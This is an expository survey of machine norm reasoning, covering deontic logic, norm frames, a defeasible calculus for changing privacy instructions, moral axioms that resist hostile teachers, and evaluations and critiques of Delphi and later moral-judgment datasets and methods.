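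The repair has to restrict steps that combine O(*a* | *b*) with the fact *b* to get a plain O*a*, because allowing them could bring the contradiction back. This restriction can make it harder to work out what someone with an angry neighbour at the door should do now, given what has already happened. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several other families of solution, including ones that add times to obligations. In the blender example, the duty until five was to leave the blender alone, and afterwards the duty is to apologize. Gupta and colleagues express obligations as constraints in a programming language that excludes unacceptable combinations of facts, and report that this resolves the old paradoxes.

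### Norm frames

The norm frame shown earlier had plain words in its slots, but working versions contain logical statements. A frame for the blender norm could look like this, with question marks in front of variables:

```
context:     (and (isa ?home Apartment)
                  (locatedIn ?person ?home)
                  (timeOfDay 5am))
behavior:    (and (isa ?act RunningABlender)
                  (doneBy ?act ?person))
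evaluation:  Impermissible
```

The evaluation can only be obligatory, optional or impermissible, so the format again cannot record that an act is rude. But the logical form lets a program use background knowledge to work out which acts the norm covers.

Separating the context from the behavior also prevents a strange inference. In standard deontic logic, whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory. If you ought to apologize to a neighbour you woke, it follows that you ought to have woken one, because the apology implies that you did. In a frame, waking the neighbour belongs to the context and only the apology is obligatory. Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, criticise rules of thumb for combining context and behavior.

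Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) point out in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* that obligations extend to more general acts and prohibitions to more specific ones. If you must wear a helmet, you must wear head protection. If your sister tells you not to help her cook, you must not help her cook vegetables. But if she tells you to cook on Monday, it doesn't follow that you must help her cook, since you could cook alone.

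Some norms that appear to conflict are therefore compatible, such as "You must cook" and "Helping to cook is optional." Earlier work treated such pairs as conflicts and gave priority to the more specific norm. When norms do conflict, designers of multi-agent systems commonly give priority to the more specific norm, the more recent norm, or the norm from the higher authority.

### Karli's medical records

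People revise their instructions as their lives change. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) presents a calculus for handling such changes. In its example, a woman called Karli tells an AI agent what to do with her medical information. The calculus separates her statements from the beliefs the agent infers from them, since people rarely list every exception in advance.

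For sensitive information, the agent assumes that an act is forbidden unless it can prove otherwise. An act is permitted if Karli has stated a permission that covers it in the current context, unless one of two kinds of prohibition defeats the permission:

- a later prohibition that covers everything the permission covers;
- a prohibition from any time that covers this act but only part of what the permission covers.

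Here is how the rules work as Karli speaks.

1. She says, "Do not share my medical records." The agent may not share any of them.
2. She marries and says, "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking." The old prohibition covers everything in this permission, but it came earlier, so it doesn't defeat it. The agent may now tell her husband about her prescriptions. It may not tell him about her other health conditions, or tell her mother anything.
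3. She has children and says, "You must share my health conditions with my children." This adds another exception in the same way.
4. Suppose she now repeats, "Do not share my medical records." The prohibition covers both permissions and is more recent, so it defeats them. Her husband and children lose access.

In these steps, when a broad prohibition conflicts with a narrower permission, their order determines which one applies. Order doesn't matter when the prohibition is the narrower of the two. For example, if Karli says that the agent may share her records but must not tell her husband about her prescriptions, the exception for her husband holds whichever instruction comes first.

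In the calculus, a new general prohibition therefore cancels an older specific permission, but a new general permission does not cancel an older specific prohibition. This is cautious with private information, because when the agent makes a mistake, it will usually share too little. But other readings are also reasonable. A parent who says "Do not share my medical records" after making special arrangements for the children may well expect those arrangements to still apply.

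The default matters when Karli hasn't mentioned something.

| What Karli has said | Act | If acts are forbidden by default | If acts are allowed by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Telling her husband her prescriptions | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Not to share her medical records | Telling her husband her prescriptions | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The same, then that her husband may know her prescriptions | Telling her husband her prescriptions | Allowed | Allowed |
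| The same two statements | Telling her mother her prescriptions | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The same two statements | Telling a colleague her favourite food | Forbidden | Allowed |

Olson and colleagues recommend the strict default for personal information and the lenient one for harmless acts such as walking or sitting. Someone has to decide which acts are harmless before applying the calculus, and the answer can depend on the time of day, as with running a blender at noon or at five in the morning.

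"You must share" is also weaker than it sounds, because the agent treats an obligation as a permission. It consults norms only after choosing a plan, to check whether it may carry the plan out, so an obligation will never lead it to contact Karli's children. The calculus could prevent an action, such as a kitchen robot waking the neighbours, but couldn't prompt one, such as the robot apologizing.

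### A detail in the wrong slot

The calculus decides which norm is broader by comparing their behaviors, not their contexts, which can produce odd results. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot, "You may run the blender if my child is ill," and a week later says, "Don't run the blender at 5am." If the child is ill at 5am, both contexts hold. Both norms concern the same behavior, running the blender, so neither counts as more specific. The newer norm therefore takes precedence, and the robot doesn't run the blender.

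Moving the child into the behavior slot, as "running the blender to feed an ill child", makes the permission narrower than the prohibition. The result at 5am is the same, because the later prohibition covers the permission. But if the robot's owner first bans "running the blender to feed an ill child" and then permits running the blender at 5am, the result depends on the slot. The ban still holds if the child is in the behavior slot, but the later permission overrides it if the child is in the context slot. Two people who translate the same English sentences into frames can therefore get opposite answers without disagreeing about any norm.

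The agent also needs the information that prescriptions are part of medical records. Without it, a new ban on sharing medical records won't cancel an old permission to discuss prescriptions, and the agent will disclose them.

Olson and colleagues prove that the calculus never infers that an act is both permissible and impermissible. Under the strict default, this is true almost by design, since "impermissible" just means that the agent found no proof of permission. Consistency keeps the agent's behavior predictable, but its answers may still differ from what Karli wants.

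### Testing the calculus in conversation

The researchers built the calculus into SocialBot, a dialogue agent that learns what people like and whom it may tell. They tested it on 1,536 artificial dialogues designed to cover the possible types of conflict, and it gave the expected reply in all of them. In each dialogue, one user states two preferences and two norms, and another user then asks about the preferences.

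In one dialogue, Plato likes juice and soda. He says, "Do not share my preferences about drinks with Socrates," and then, "You may share my preferences about juice." When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the expected answer, which the researchers consider right, is "I can't say." The prohibition covers more drinks and the permission covers more people, so neither falls entirely within the other. Both apply when Socrates asks about juice, and the prohibition takes precedence there, whichever came first.

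But Plato mentioned juice last, and he might have meant it as an exception for Socrates. Because the researchers wrote the labels themselves, the perfect score shows that SocialBot interpreted these sentences and applied the rules correctly, but not that people who say such things would be happy with the result. Olson and colleagues are collecting conversations with real users, which could show whether they would be. They acknowledge that the test involved only one kind of action and that the calculus cannot weigh one person's norms against another's.

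### Moral axioms and hostile teachers

Olson and Forbus put Olson's earlier proposal into practice by building an agent with moral principles that its teachers cannot override. They chose five such principles, or axioms. Four prohibit harming others, treating them unfairly, restricting their freedom and blocking their access to resources, and the fifth requires helping others.

The agent treats testimony as evidence. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on its confidence in each evaluation, and believes an evaluation when the average of the two reaches 0.9. Before adopting a belief, it checks whether the axioms already imply an answer. Suppose its teachers insist that kicking dogs is good. The agent's background knowledge includes that a dog is an agent and that kicking an agent harms it. Since harming is forbidden, the agent concludes that kicking a dog is forbidden, no matter how often the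 teachers repeat their claim.

To test this, Olson and Forbus collected descriptions of bad behavior from psychological studies of the difference between morality and convention. They reversed the verdicts to create an "Inverted World", where hitting people and eating with your fingers are both obligatory. Two versions of the agent learned from this world. An ideal agent would reject its moral norms but accept its conventions.

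| Norms tested | Without axioms | With axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral verdicts kept correct | 0 of 34 | 28 of 34 |
| Inverted conventions learned | 75 of 75 | 74 of 75 |

The one convention that the agent with axioms refused was talking back to a teacher, which it classified as harm.

All six moral failures involved the duty to help. The agent resisted bad teaching in all 27 cases that depended on a prohibition, but in only one of seven that depended on an obligation. This is because specific actions inherit prohibitions from general ones, but not obligations. A ban on harm covers kicking, hitting and every other kind of harm, whereas a duty to help doesn't require any particular kind of help, because you can fulfil it in other ways. The agent therefore had no grounds to reject a teacher's claim that you should not help an injured person. Olson and Forbus suggest adding more specific duties,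 such as donating once a year, but each one makes the list of norms longer and easier to dispute.

The test also somewhat favoured the axioms. When the original studies disagreed about whether an act was moral or conventional, the researchers chose the label that fitted their principles. They also added missing concepts to the agent's knowledge base by hand.

An obvious objection is that someone has to choose the axioms. Olson and Forbus reply that some acts are simply wrong, and that basic moral principles are universal and do not depend on what a culture believes. Many people would accept a ban on harm, but they agree less about how the agent should apply it. The paper discusses a Brahman belief that eating chicken after a funeral is morally wrong because it harms a soul in the afterlife. Olson and Forbus want their agent to reject this as a moral rule, though it could still learn it as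 a convention. They disagree with the believer about what happens to souls, and the axiom against harm doesn't settle that question, so the people who write the knowledge base decide it.

Relying on background knowledge also leaves a way around the axioms. A hostile teacher who can't persuade the agent that harming dogs is fine could try to teach it that kicking dogs doesn't hurt them. The experiment didn't test this, because it reversed only the verdicts and not the facts.

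Fixed axioms are also unsuitable for learning what a group believes. *Normative Testimony and Belief Functions* (2024) sets out principles for that task, including that the learner must not disregard any group of speakers. To describe the Inverted World accurately, an agent has to record that its inhabitants approve of hitting people, and it needs the axioms only when deciding whether to join them.

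### Translating rules of thumb automatically

Nobody is going to write 292,000 logical formulas by hand. Chanin and Hunter (2023), in *Neuro-symbolic Commonsense Social Reasoning*, tried to translate the rules of thumb in Social Chemistry 101 automatically. A program first turned each sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, and then turned the graph into first-order logic, which can make statements about all objects of a kind. Their example is "It's rude to hang up on someone":

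```
hang-up(H) ∧ :ARG2(H, S) ∧ someone(S) → BAD(H)
```

In words, if H is an act of hanging up and S is the person on the other end, then H is bad. The translation first produced "rude(H)" and then replaced it with "BAD(H)". Every rule ends in one of four verdicts: good, not good, bad or not bad, so the distinction between "rude", "cruel" and "illegal" is lost.

The program also translated the situation, such as hanging up on a cousin, into a list of facts. A theorem prover then tried to derive the rule's verdict from those facts. Ordinary provers need exact matches, so a rule about children would not apply to a "kid". Chanin and Hunter's prover instead compared numerical representations of the words' meanings and accepted close matches. It could also merge parts of a graph, so a rule about dogs could apply to a white dog.

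Researchers tested the system on 10,000 pairs of rules and situations. The prover was supposed to derive the verdict when the rule belonged to the situation and fail when the rule was a random substitute. It missed most matches when merging was limited, because two sentences about the same thing rarely have the same structure. The system did not allow merges that would remove a "not" or break the link between a pronoun and its noun. It also had trouble with opposites, and failed to infer that a small gift is one that isn't too big.

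The blender norm would have the same problem. "Making a smoothie before work" doesn't mention a blender or a time, and a person connects it to the norm by knowing how smoothies are made. The translation preserves what the sentence states but doesn't add this background knowledge.

Some of the failures may be faults in the test. In one sample that Chanin and Hunter print, the rule is that it's bad to enable harmful behavior, and the situation is "not wanting to enable my grandparents hurting themselves". The narrator is following the rule, so a sound logical system should not conclude that this is bad, but the test would count that correct result as a miss. Social Chemistry 101 has a label for whether the person takes the action, which would have shown the difference.

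### Language models and deontic inference

Another option is to leave the norms in English and have a language model reason with them. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models draw valid conclusions about duties and permissions. Their main test has 640 problems in 11 patterns, such as inferring "It is permitted to answer" from "It is obligatory to answer". The five models tested date from 2024, and current models are far stronger.

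GPT-4o answered 84% of the questions correctly without examples and 97% when the prompt included one example of each pattern. Its errors fell mostly into a few patterns. It accepted the step from obligation to permission in only 57% of cases, although it always accepted the logically equivalent step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". The calculus that Karli's agent uses relies on the first step, because it turns every obligation into a permission.

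The wording of the problems explains at least some of this. One problem asks whether "You must take care of your health" implies "You can choose to take care of your health". GPT-4o answered no, because a choice implies that you may also decide against it. Most English speakers would probably agree. The benchmark uses "can choose to" to mean "permitted", but it sounds more like "optional", and an obligatory act can't be optional.

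In another pattern, the benchmark's answer contradicts standard deontic logic. Under that logic, "you must post the letter" implies "you must post the letter or burn it", because posting the letter makes "post it or burn it" true. Ordinary speakers reject this inference because the second sentence sounds like permission to burn the letter. The puzzle is known as Ross's paradox. Ozeki and colleagues side with the speakers, and GPT-4o agreed with them only 40% of the time without examples. With examples, including one about a letter that someone might mail or burn, it always agreed. It had learned which standard the benchmark uses, so the improvement doesn't show that it had learned to reason better.

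The clearest weakness was that what a sentence was about affected GPT-4o's judgment of its logic. GPT-4o answered 94% of problems correctly when they agreed with common sense, 87% when they contained nonsense words and 72% when they contradicted common sense, as in "It is not obligatory to care for your children". People make the same kind of mistake. This weakness is a particular problem when norms conflict, because a program may then need to follow an instruction to a conclusion that sounds wrong.

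### Considerations without a verdict

The logical formats are meant to resolve every conflict, but ValuePrism, a dataset described in *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), leaves conflicts open. For each situation, it lists values, rights and duties, and marks whether each one supports the action, opposes it or could do either. Values are goods or ideals people pursue, such as happiness or justice. Rights are claims people have against others, and duties are what people owe to others or to society. Philosophers would call most of these pro tanto considerations, which count for or against an action but can be outweighed.

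The paper's example is "Telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings".

| Consideration | Effect |
|---|---|
| Value: honesty | Opposes |
| Value: friend's well-being | Supports |

Each consideration has a short explanation. For honesty, it is that telling the truth may be better even if it hurts. The entry contains no ruling on whether to lie, and two people can accept all of it and still disagree about what to do. In this format, the sick child's breakfast might look like this:

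```
situation:  Running a blender at 5am to feed a sick child
value:      the child's health                  supports
value:      consideration for others            opposes
right:      the neighbour's right to quiet      opposes
duty:       to care for your child              supports
```

The neighbour's claim stays on the list even if the child's needs are more important. That would help explain why the parent should apologize, which a verdict of "permitted" doesn't explain.

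Sorensen and colleagues started with 1.3 million questions people had typed into a public demo of Delphi, the model that judged short descriptions of conduct. They filtered these to 31,000 situations and reduced sexual and offensive material to 5%. GPT-4 then wrote 218,000 considerations, an average of about seven per situation, along with their explanations and effects.

Three annotators checked each item in a tenth of the data. All three approved 91% of the considerations and agreed with 87% of the labels for support or opposition. Annotators could also add anything missing, but did so only 0.35% of the time. This low rate is weak evidence that the lists are complete, as with the machine-written drafts for VideoNorms. In a further study, 613 Americans from varied backgrounds judged considerations for 100 situations. The researchers found no significant differences between demographic groups,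 though they note that people in other countries might answer differently.

Like the defeasible rules of thumb, this format could produce excuses for terrible acts. Sorensen and colleagues checked for this with Kaleido, a smaller model they trained on ValuePrism. They wrote ten situations that they thought nothing could justify and ten that they thought nothing could count against. Kaleido generated no justifications for the first ten and no objections to the second ten. The test is small, but the result is encouraging.

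Kaleido does make more ordinary mistakes. For "Driving at the maximum speed of the road", it lists efficiency in favour of the action but lists safety, rule-following, law-abiding behavior and the duty to follow traffic laws against it. Driving at the speed limit is legal, so the model seems to have responded to the idea of driving fast.

The list also shows why it is hard to turn considerations into a verdict. Sorensen and colleagues offer a formula for anyone who wants one:

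```
verdict = sum of (relevance × support) over all considerations
```

Relevance is how likely the model thinks it is that a consideration bears on the situation, and support is positive or negative. In the driving example, rule-following, law-abiding behavior and the duty to follow traffic laws are nearly the same objection, but the formula counts it three times. Relevance also doesn't measure importance. The neighbour's sleep and the child's health are both clearly relevant in the blender example, so the formula could give them equal weight. On judgments from Social Chemistry 101, the formula was right 48% of the time, barely better than the 47% from always choosing the most common answer. Adjusting its output to that dataset raised the figure to 63%, so the lists contain useful information about people's verdicts, but someone still has to decide how much each consideration matters.

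## Training and testing AI models on norm collections

A language model can learn from a collection of norms once someone has turned the entries into questions and answers. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) did this with five collections in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* They combined them into the Commonsense Norm Bank and used it to train Delphi, the model that produces moral judgments of short descriptions of conduct. The Commonsense Norm Bank is a different dataset from NormBank, the later collection that attaches conditions to behaviors.

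| Source | What it contains | Items in the Norm Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | Rules of thumb | 1,449,134 |
| Moral Stories | Moral and immoral actions from 12,000 stories | 144,000 |
| Scruples | Pairs of actions, one less ethical than the other | 28,296 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Online posts labelled for offensiveness | 28,242 |
| ETHICS | Short scenarios chosen to be uncontroversial | 20,948 |

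About 87% of the 1.7 million items come from Social Chemistry 101, so Delphi is mostly a model of its rules of thumb.

### Six items from one rule

Jiang and colleagues use the blender norm to explain what a rule of thumb is. If the situation behind it was "making a smoothie before work while my neighbour sleeps", their templates would turn it into something like this:

| Input | Answer |
|---|---|
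| It's rude to run a blender at 5am | Yes, it's rude |
| It's polite to run a blender at 5am | No, it's rude |
| Running a blender at 5am | It's rude |
| Is running a blender at 5am ok? | It's rude |
| Running a blender at 5am, when making a smoothie before work while my neighbour sleeps | It's rude |
| Is running a blender at 5am ok, given making a smoothie before work while my neighbour sleeps? | It's rude |

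The first two items are labeled "agree" and "disagree", and the other four are labeled "negative". The alternatives to "negative" are "positive" and "discretionary" (the choice is up to the person).

The 1.7 million items are therefore based on far fewer human judgments. Moral Stories, for example, has 24,000 actions, each written in six ways to give the 144,000 items in the table. If the other sources follow the published templates as closely, the whole Norm Bank is based on about 320,000 judgments.

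The conversion to the Norm Bank keeps the action, the situation, the judgment in words and a simplified version of the five-step judgment label. It leaves out the other labels, including the estimate of how many people would agree, so an opinion that an annotator marked as unpopular looks the same there as one that nearly everyone accepts.

The conversion also adds content that no annotator wrote. A program produced the opposite statements, such as the one calling the blender polite. The published examples turn "kind" into "rude" and "okay" into "wrong", so Delphi was trained a lot on rejecting absurd statements and little on choosing between "rude" and "wrong". The labels "agree" and "disagree" are meant to show what society in general thinks, but they are usually based on one annotator's sentence. Moral Stories, ETHICS and the online posts had no written verdicts, so the researchers added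 phrases such as "It's fine" to match the labels.

### What the 92.8% measures

Jiang and colleagues built Delphi by training UNICORN on the Norm Bank. UNICORN is a version of Google's T5 model with 11 billion parameters that some of them had already trained on common-sense questions. The journal version of their work, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), gives Delphi's accuracy on unseen items as 92.8%, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 when given no examples. Delphi is now of historical interest, and these scores don't show what current models can do.

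Delphi's 92.8% score is the average of two figures in the preprint, 91.2% for open questions and 94.3% for yes/no questions. For a sample of items, three crowdworkers voted on whether each of Delphi's written answers was plausible, so the score is not a simple count of matching labels. Other ways of scoring the model give quite different results.

| Measure, in % | Delphi | GPT-3 with 30 examples | Always the commonest label |
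|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions, three labels | 80.4 | 49.9 | 40.6 |
| Open questions, two labels | 93.5 | 68.9 | 66.1 |
| Open questions, people accept the wording | 91.2 | 83.9 | – |
| Yes/no questions, two labels | 98.0 | 82.2 | 50.0 |
| Yes/no questions, people accept the wording | 94.3 | 81.6 | – |

The two-label score counts "positive" and "discretionary" as the same answer. This removes about two thirds of Delphi's errors on open questions, so most of its mistakes confused good actions with permissible ones. Jiang and colleagues argue that the boundary is often unclear, as with eating apples. They are right about apples, but the distinction matters for buying dinner for a friend who lent you a car, which is good but optional. An even coarser automatic check of the wording sorted about 1,000 phrases into positive and negative, so it counted "it's wrong" as correct where the annotator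 had written "it's rude".

A smaller version of the model reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the data, somewhat more than a thousand items, and 93.2% after training on all of it. Most of what the test measures was therefore easy to learn from relatively few examples, perhaps because the model had already learned it from ordinary text.

### Mowing the lawn at night

To see whether Delphi could adjust to new facts, Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations by adding details to simpler ones. One series is close to the blender norm:

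| Detail added to "mowing the lawn late at night" | Delphi's answer |
|---|---|
| None | Rude |
| The person lives far from anyone else | Okay |
| The neighbours cannot hear the noise | Okay |
| The neighbours are in town | Rude |

These are sensible answers, and they cover the case of the isolated farmer, who is wrongly condemned under the one-sentence norm. Delphi was right in 88.7% of the 259 cases. The journal version reports a lead of 16.1 points over GPT-3 with 30 examples in its prompt. GPT-3 did better with three examples, which reduces Delphi's lead to 13.3 points.

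In another experiment, varied contexts in the training data improved the smaller model's accuracy. The researchers trained it on either the 7% of situations that had no added context or a random 1% that included situations with and without added context. The random sample was a seventh of the size but gave higher accuracy, 89.7% against 87.1%.

Other small changes in wording produced strange results. Delphi rated practising the drums as acceptable at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It rated torturing a cat "in secret" as cruel, but doing it "if others don't see it" as okay. It rated genocide as wrong, but as okay "if it creates jobs". Jiang and colleagues think harmless phrases that usually accompany good actions can wrongly change the verdict.

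NormBank reports the opposite mistake. Delphi, for example, disapproved of a runner's heavy breathing. A model that ignores context in this way would also condemn yelling on a roller coaster. A model that has learned which words tend to go with which verdicts would be expected to make both mistakes. The lawn answers could come from the same kind of learning, since "cannot hear the noise" usually excuses noise.

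Jiang and colleagues tried to correct such errors with a second system, Delphi-Hybrid. It splits an event into parts, rewords it, and asks Delphi about every version. It also applies ten moral rules based on the work of the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". The system then looks for the set of verdicts with the highest total:

```
total = weights of the verdicts kept
        + 1 for each conflicting pair that is not kept whole
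```

A verdict on the whole event has a weight of 3, while a verdict on one part or from a rule has a weight of 1. Suppose Delphi approves of genocide that creates jobs, and several verdicts from the parts and rules conflict with this approval but not with each other. Dropping the approval loses 3 points and gains 1 for each conflict it resolves, so it takes at least four such verdicts to remove it. A majority vote among the remaining verdicts decides the answer. Accuracy was 3.7 points higher than with Delphi alone on difficult questions from users and 2 points lower on ordinary Norm Bank items.

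### Who has the right to own property?

The researchers also tested Delphi for prejudice. They combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people, which gave 8,094 sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that everyone has all of these rights, and counted each time Delphi disagreed with a sentence as evidence of bias.

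Delphi gave the wrong answer for 1.3% of the sentences, or about 105. The error rate was 6.1% for descriptions of social and economic status, such as "homeless people", and zero for gender and sexual orientation. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right" in the sentences, the overall error rate fell to 0.2%.

Some of the errors may be correct descriptions of the world. A number of the sentences say that a group suffers an abuse, such as being held in slavery, and the expected answer is to disagree. A model that agrees is counted as biased, even if the group does suffer the abuse. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the original wording may lead Delphi to describe the world as it is, and they take the improvement with "should" as a sign that Delphi can tell how the world is from how it should be. The word "should" may instead simply make agreement more likely,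 given how strongly obligation words affect other language models.

The researchers then had people correct Delphi's answers to 78,131 questions, many about race, gender or other identities, that users had asked its public demo. Also training Delphi on these corrections reduced the error rate from 1.3% to 0.7%. The researchers kept conflicting answers from different annotators, whereas most Norm Bank items had only one answer to begin with.

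### The critique by Talat and colleagues

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that a system like Delphi would be unsafe however accurate it became. They object to the task itself and use Delphi as their main example. Jiang and colleagues replied to some of their arguments in a revised version of the Delphi preprint.

One objection is that short texts are poor substitutes for situations. Jiang and colleagues had asked Delphi to compare stabbing someone "with a cheeseburger" and "over a cheeseburger", and the first phrase could mean either that the cheeseburger is the weapon or that the victim has one. Short texts also leave out facts, and it may be impossible to know beforehand which ones matter. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than in writing.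 Jiang and colleagues mostly concede the point. They list language understanding among Delphi's weaknesses and leave longer, more complex situations to future work. The lawn examples show that Delphi could often use a relevant fact, but only if the text included it.

Talat and colleagues also object that many of Delphi's judgments aren't moral. For example, its output for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "It's bad", but doing so is unwise and wrongs nobody. The journal version of the Delphi paper defends including all kinds of social judgment because psychologists have found no coherent boundary between morality and convention. That is a reasonable defence of treating rudeness and wrongness together, but it doesn't cover the soy milk example, which breaks no convention either. Social Chemistry 101 has a category label that separates advice from moral rules, and keeping it would have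 helped.

Talat and colleagues have a more fundamental objection to averaging, which is that morality is unlike guessing the weight of an ox. A crowd's average guess can be very accurate because errors in both directions cancel out and there is a true weight to check it against. They point out that prejudice against Roma people is a majority view in parts of Europe, and that many people once defended slavery. Such views change through argument, and a model that repeats the average opinion contributes no argument. They add that a collection of conflicting judgments can't produce a consistent moral system.

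In reply, Jiang and colleagues compare moral judgments to guesses about the number of marbles in a jar. They suggest that if objective moral truths exist, averaging many judgments may bring us closer to them, and if not, the average still describes what people think. They don't commit to either view. They also appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for principles behind people's judgments of particular cases, and later argued that principles should also correct those judgments. This approach allows the judgments to conflict at the start, as long as someone reconciles them.

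Jiang and colleagues are right that conflicting judgments are a legitimate starting point, but they admit that Delphi doesn't reconcile them in the way that approach requires. Averaging judgments removes errors that differ from person to person, but not an error that most people share, such as a common prejudice. The journal version of their paper warns that Delphi can inherit the shared prejudices of its annotators.

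"Averaging" is also not quite accurate, because most rules of thumb have a single author and a single set of labels, which left few repeated judgments to average. Much of the disagreement was lost earlier, when the conversion left out the estimates of how many people would agree, and more was lost in the test, where a majority of three raters decided whether an answer was acceptable. A user who reads "It's rude" can't tell whether nearly everyone thinks so or only slightly more than half.

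The remaining dispute is whether Delphi describes morality or prescribes it. Jiang and colleagues, who built Delphi, call it descriptive. Talat and colleagues reply that giving a moral judgment means saying how people ought to act, whatever the speaker calls it. They add that a description of people's views does not need a "moral textbook" for machines, which is what Jiang and colleagues call the Norm Bank. Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported moral opinions since 1981 without endorsing them, and warn users not to treat Delphi as an authority or ask it for advice.

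The comparison with a survey works for the Norm Bank, which records what some people wrote, but less well for Delphi's answers. A survey reports what share of people in a country disapprove of something, whereas Delphi prints "It's rude". Talat and colleagues go too far in treating every such sentence as a prescription, because a travel guide can use the same words to report a local custom. But readers of a guide know whose custom it is. Delphi's demo received more than four million questions, and its answers didn't name the people whose opinions they reflected.

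How people use Delphi's verdicts matters more than what Jiang and colleagues call them. In one experiment, the researchers had another model propose five possible next sentences for a story and used Delphi's scores to choose among them. Readers rated the resulting stories as more caring and as better for the characters. The critics are right that Delphi's verdicts worked as a standard of conduct here, because they determined what the program wrote. The same is true when a verdict blocks an action or a chatbot's reply.

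They also ask who is responsible for a bad verdict. Delphi combines the judgments of many workers into new ones that none of them made, and the workers can't correct the result. Jiang and colleagues answer that people should decide when and how to use such systems, and that the law should prevent misuse. Delphi-Hybrid makes errors easier to find by letting users see which rule or part of the event affected the answer, but this doesn't settle who is responsible for them. Talat and colleagues would prefer safety measures that, like seat belts, need no moral judgment from the machine. This is good advice for many products, but it is harder to follow for a chatbot that people ask moral questions, such as how to treat their neighbours.

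### Moral judgments without labels

The Delphi paper concluded that researchers have to teach models morality explicitly. A later paper, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026), casts doubt on this. It tested whether models can label moral statements without seeing any human labels. The four models tested were openly available, dated from 2024, had 7 to 70 billion parameters, and had not been trained as chatbots.

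Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for a set of labels that fit together. It starts by labelling a few statements at random. It then repeatedly picks a statement, proposes "true" or "false" for it and resolves any contradictions with the other labels. The method keeps a change if it improves this score, and sometimes keeps a worse one so that the search doesn't get stuck:

```
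score = sum of log P(label | its statement, all other labelled statements)
        − penalty for contradictions
```

The first term is high when the model can easily predict each label from the others. For example, if the model has already labelled as false the claim that quitting without notice is polite, it should also assign a high probability to "false" for "It's polite to run a blender at 5am".

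On 2,024 yes/no items from the Norm Bank, this method reached at least 81% accuracy with every model. The smallest Llama model had scored only slightly above chance when asked directly. The method also did better than the chatbot versions of the same models, and about as well as training on human labels. This result, like the good result from 0.1% of Delphi's training data, suggests that much of what the Norm Bank contains is already in ordinary text, and that a model mostly needs to learn which question to answer.

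People still supplied the standard, because the researchers measured accuracy against the annotators' labels. The models had also learned from text that people wrote, so the method replaces a known group of annotators with a much larger, mostly unknown group of writers. Coherent labels are not necessarily good ones, since a person's opinions can be consistent and still bigoted.

On ETHICS, the method raised Mistral 7B's score from 67% to 96% on everyday moral judgments, but only from 49% to 60% on questions about which of two events is more pleasant. One such question compares two games of hide and seek with a younger brother, one in which he giggles with delight and one in which he gets tired enough to nap. No common rule settles which is more pleasant, so the answer depends on the details.

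On the human rights sentences, the average error rate was 12% for the original models, 9.9% for the chatbots and 4.1% with the new method. Alizadeh and colleagues see this as a reduction in social bias, but the design of the test may explain part of it. Every group is supposed to have every right, so the correct label for "women have the right to equal pay" is also correct for the other 212 groups. A method that rewards labels for predicting each other will tend to fill in the remaining groups correctly, regardless of the model's output about them in other contexts.

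Alizadeh and colleagues also used the method to build a reward model, which scores answers so that another model can learn to produce better ones. They labelled 4,000 Norm Bank items without human help, trained a first reward model on them and used it to label the rest of the roughly 199,000 training examples. The final reward model matched the human labels 71% to 75% of the time, close to the rate for a model trained on those labels. A chatbot trained with it won 72% of comparisons against one trained with the reward model built from human labels. This result is promising for a method that needs no annotators, but the scores from both reward models often differed from the Norm Bank's labels.

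### What a high score shows

Social Chemistry 101, Moral Stories and ETHICS have been public since about 2020, so a current model may have been trained on the test items or discussions of them, and a high score could come partly from memory. One way to check is to edit the items. The classifier that was almost perfect on Moral Stories got only about half the items right when small changes to the facts reversed the correct answer. Another way is to use new material, as some of the tests from 2026 do.

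Most of the items are also uncontroversial. ETHICS deliberately excluded ambiguous cases and kept only items on which most annotators agreed. This gives a test clear answers but makes its total score a poor measure of how well a model handles hard cases. Suppose 900 of 1,000 items are obvious and 100 are difficult. A model that gets every obvious item right and guesses on the rest will score about 95%. One that also answers 80 of the difficult items correctly will score 98%. The second model is much better on the difficult items, but its total score is only three points higher.

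Label quality also affects comparisons between high-scoring models. If a single annotator labelled an item carelessly, a model that gives the better answer loses a point, while a model trained on the collection may gain one by learning that annotator's habits. The difference between scores of 96% and 98% may therefore reflect only how well each model imitates a few annotators from 2020.

A very high score is still good evidence that a model can recognise what the annotators take for granted, such as that quitting a job without notice isn't polite. It is weaker evidence that the model will recognise when a norm doesn't apply, and no evidence that it will follow the norm when it acts. A low score is easier to interpret, because a current model that often fails on such simple items either lacks knowledge that most people have or has misinterpreted the question. Reading a few dozen of its wrong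 answers will usually show which.

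## Whose judgments and which conduct the collections cover

A high score on Social Chemistry 101 shows that a model agrees with 137 people, nearly all of them long-term residents of the United States. Researchers can test whether it also agrees with other people by asking a wider group to judge the same actions. They can also compare the conduct in a collection with the moral problems people report from daily life, and check how far each norm extends beyond the place it came from.

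### The people behind the rules of thumb

Forbes and colleagues published a profile of their 137 workers. 89% identified as white and 7% as Black, 55% were women, and 94% had spent at least ten years in the United States. About 85% were between 21 and 49, 44% had a bachelor's degree, and 63% had no children. About ten workers were Black, too few to show whether Black Americans judge everyday conduct differently from white Americans. About eight workers had arrived in the country within the last ten years.

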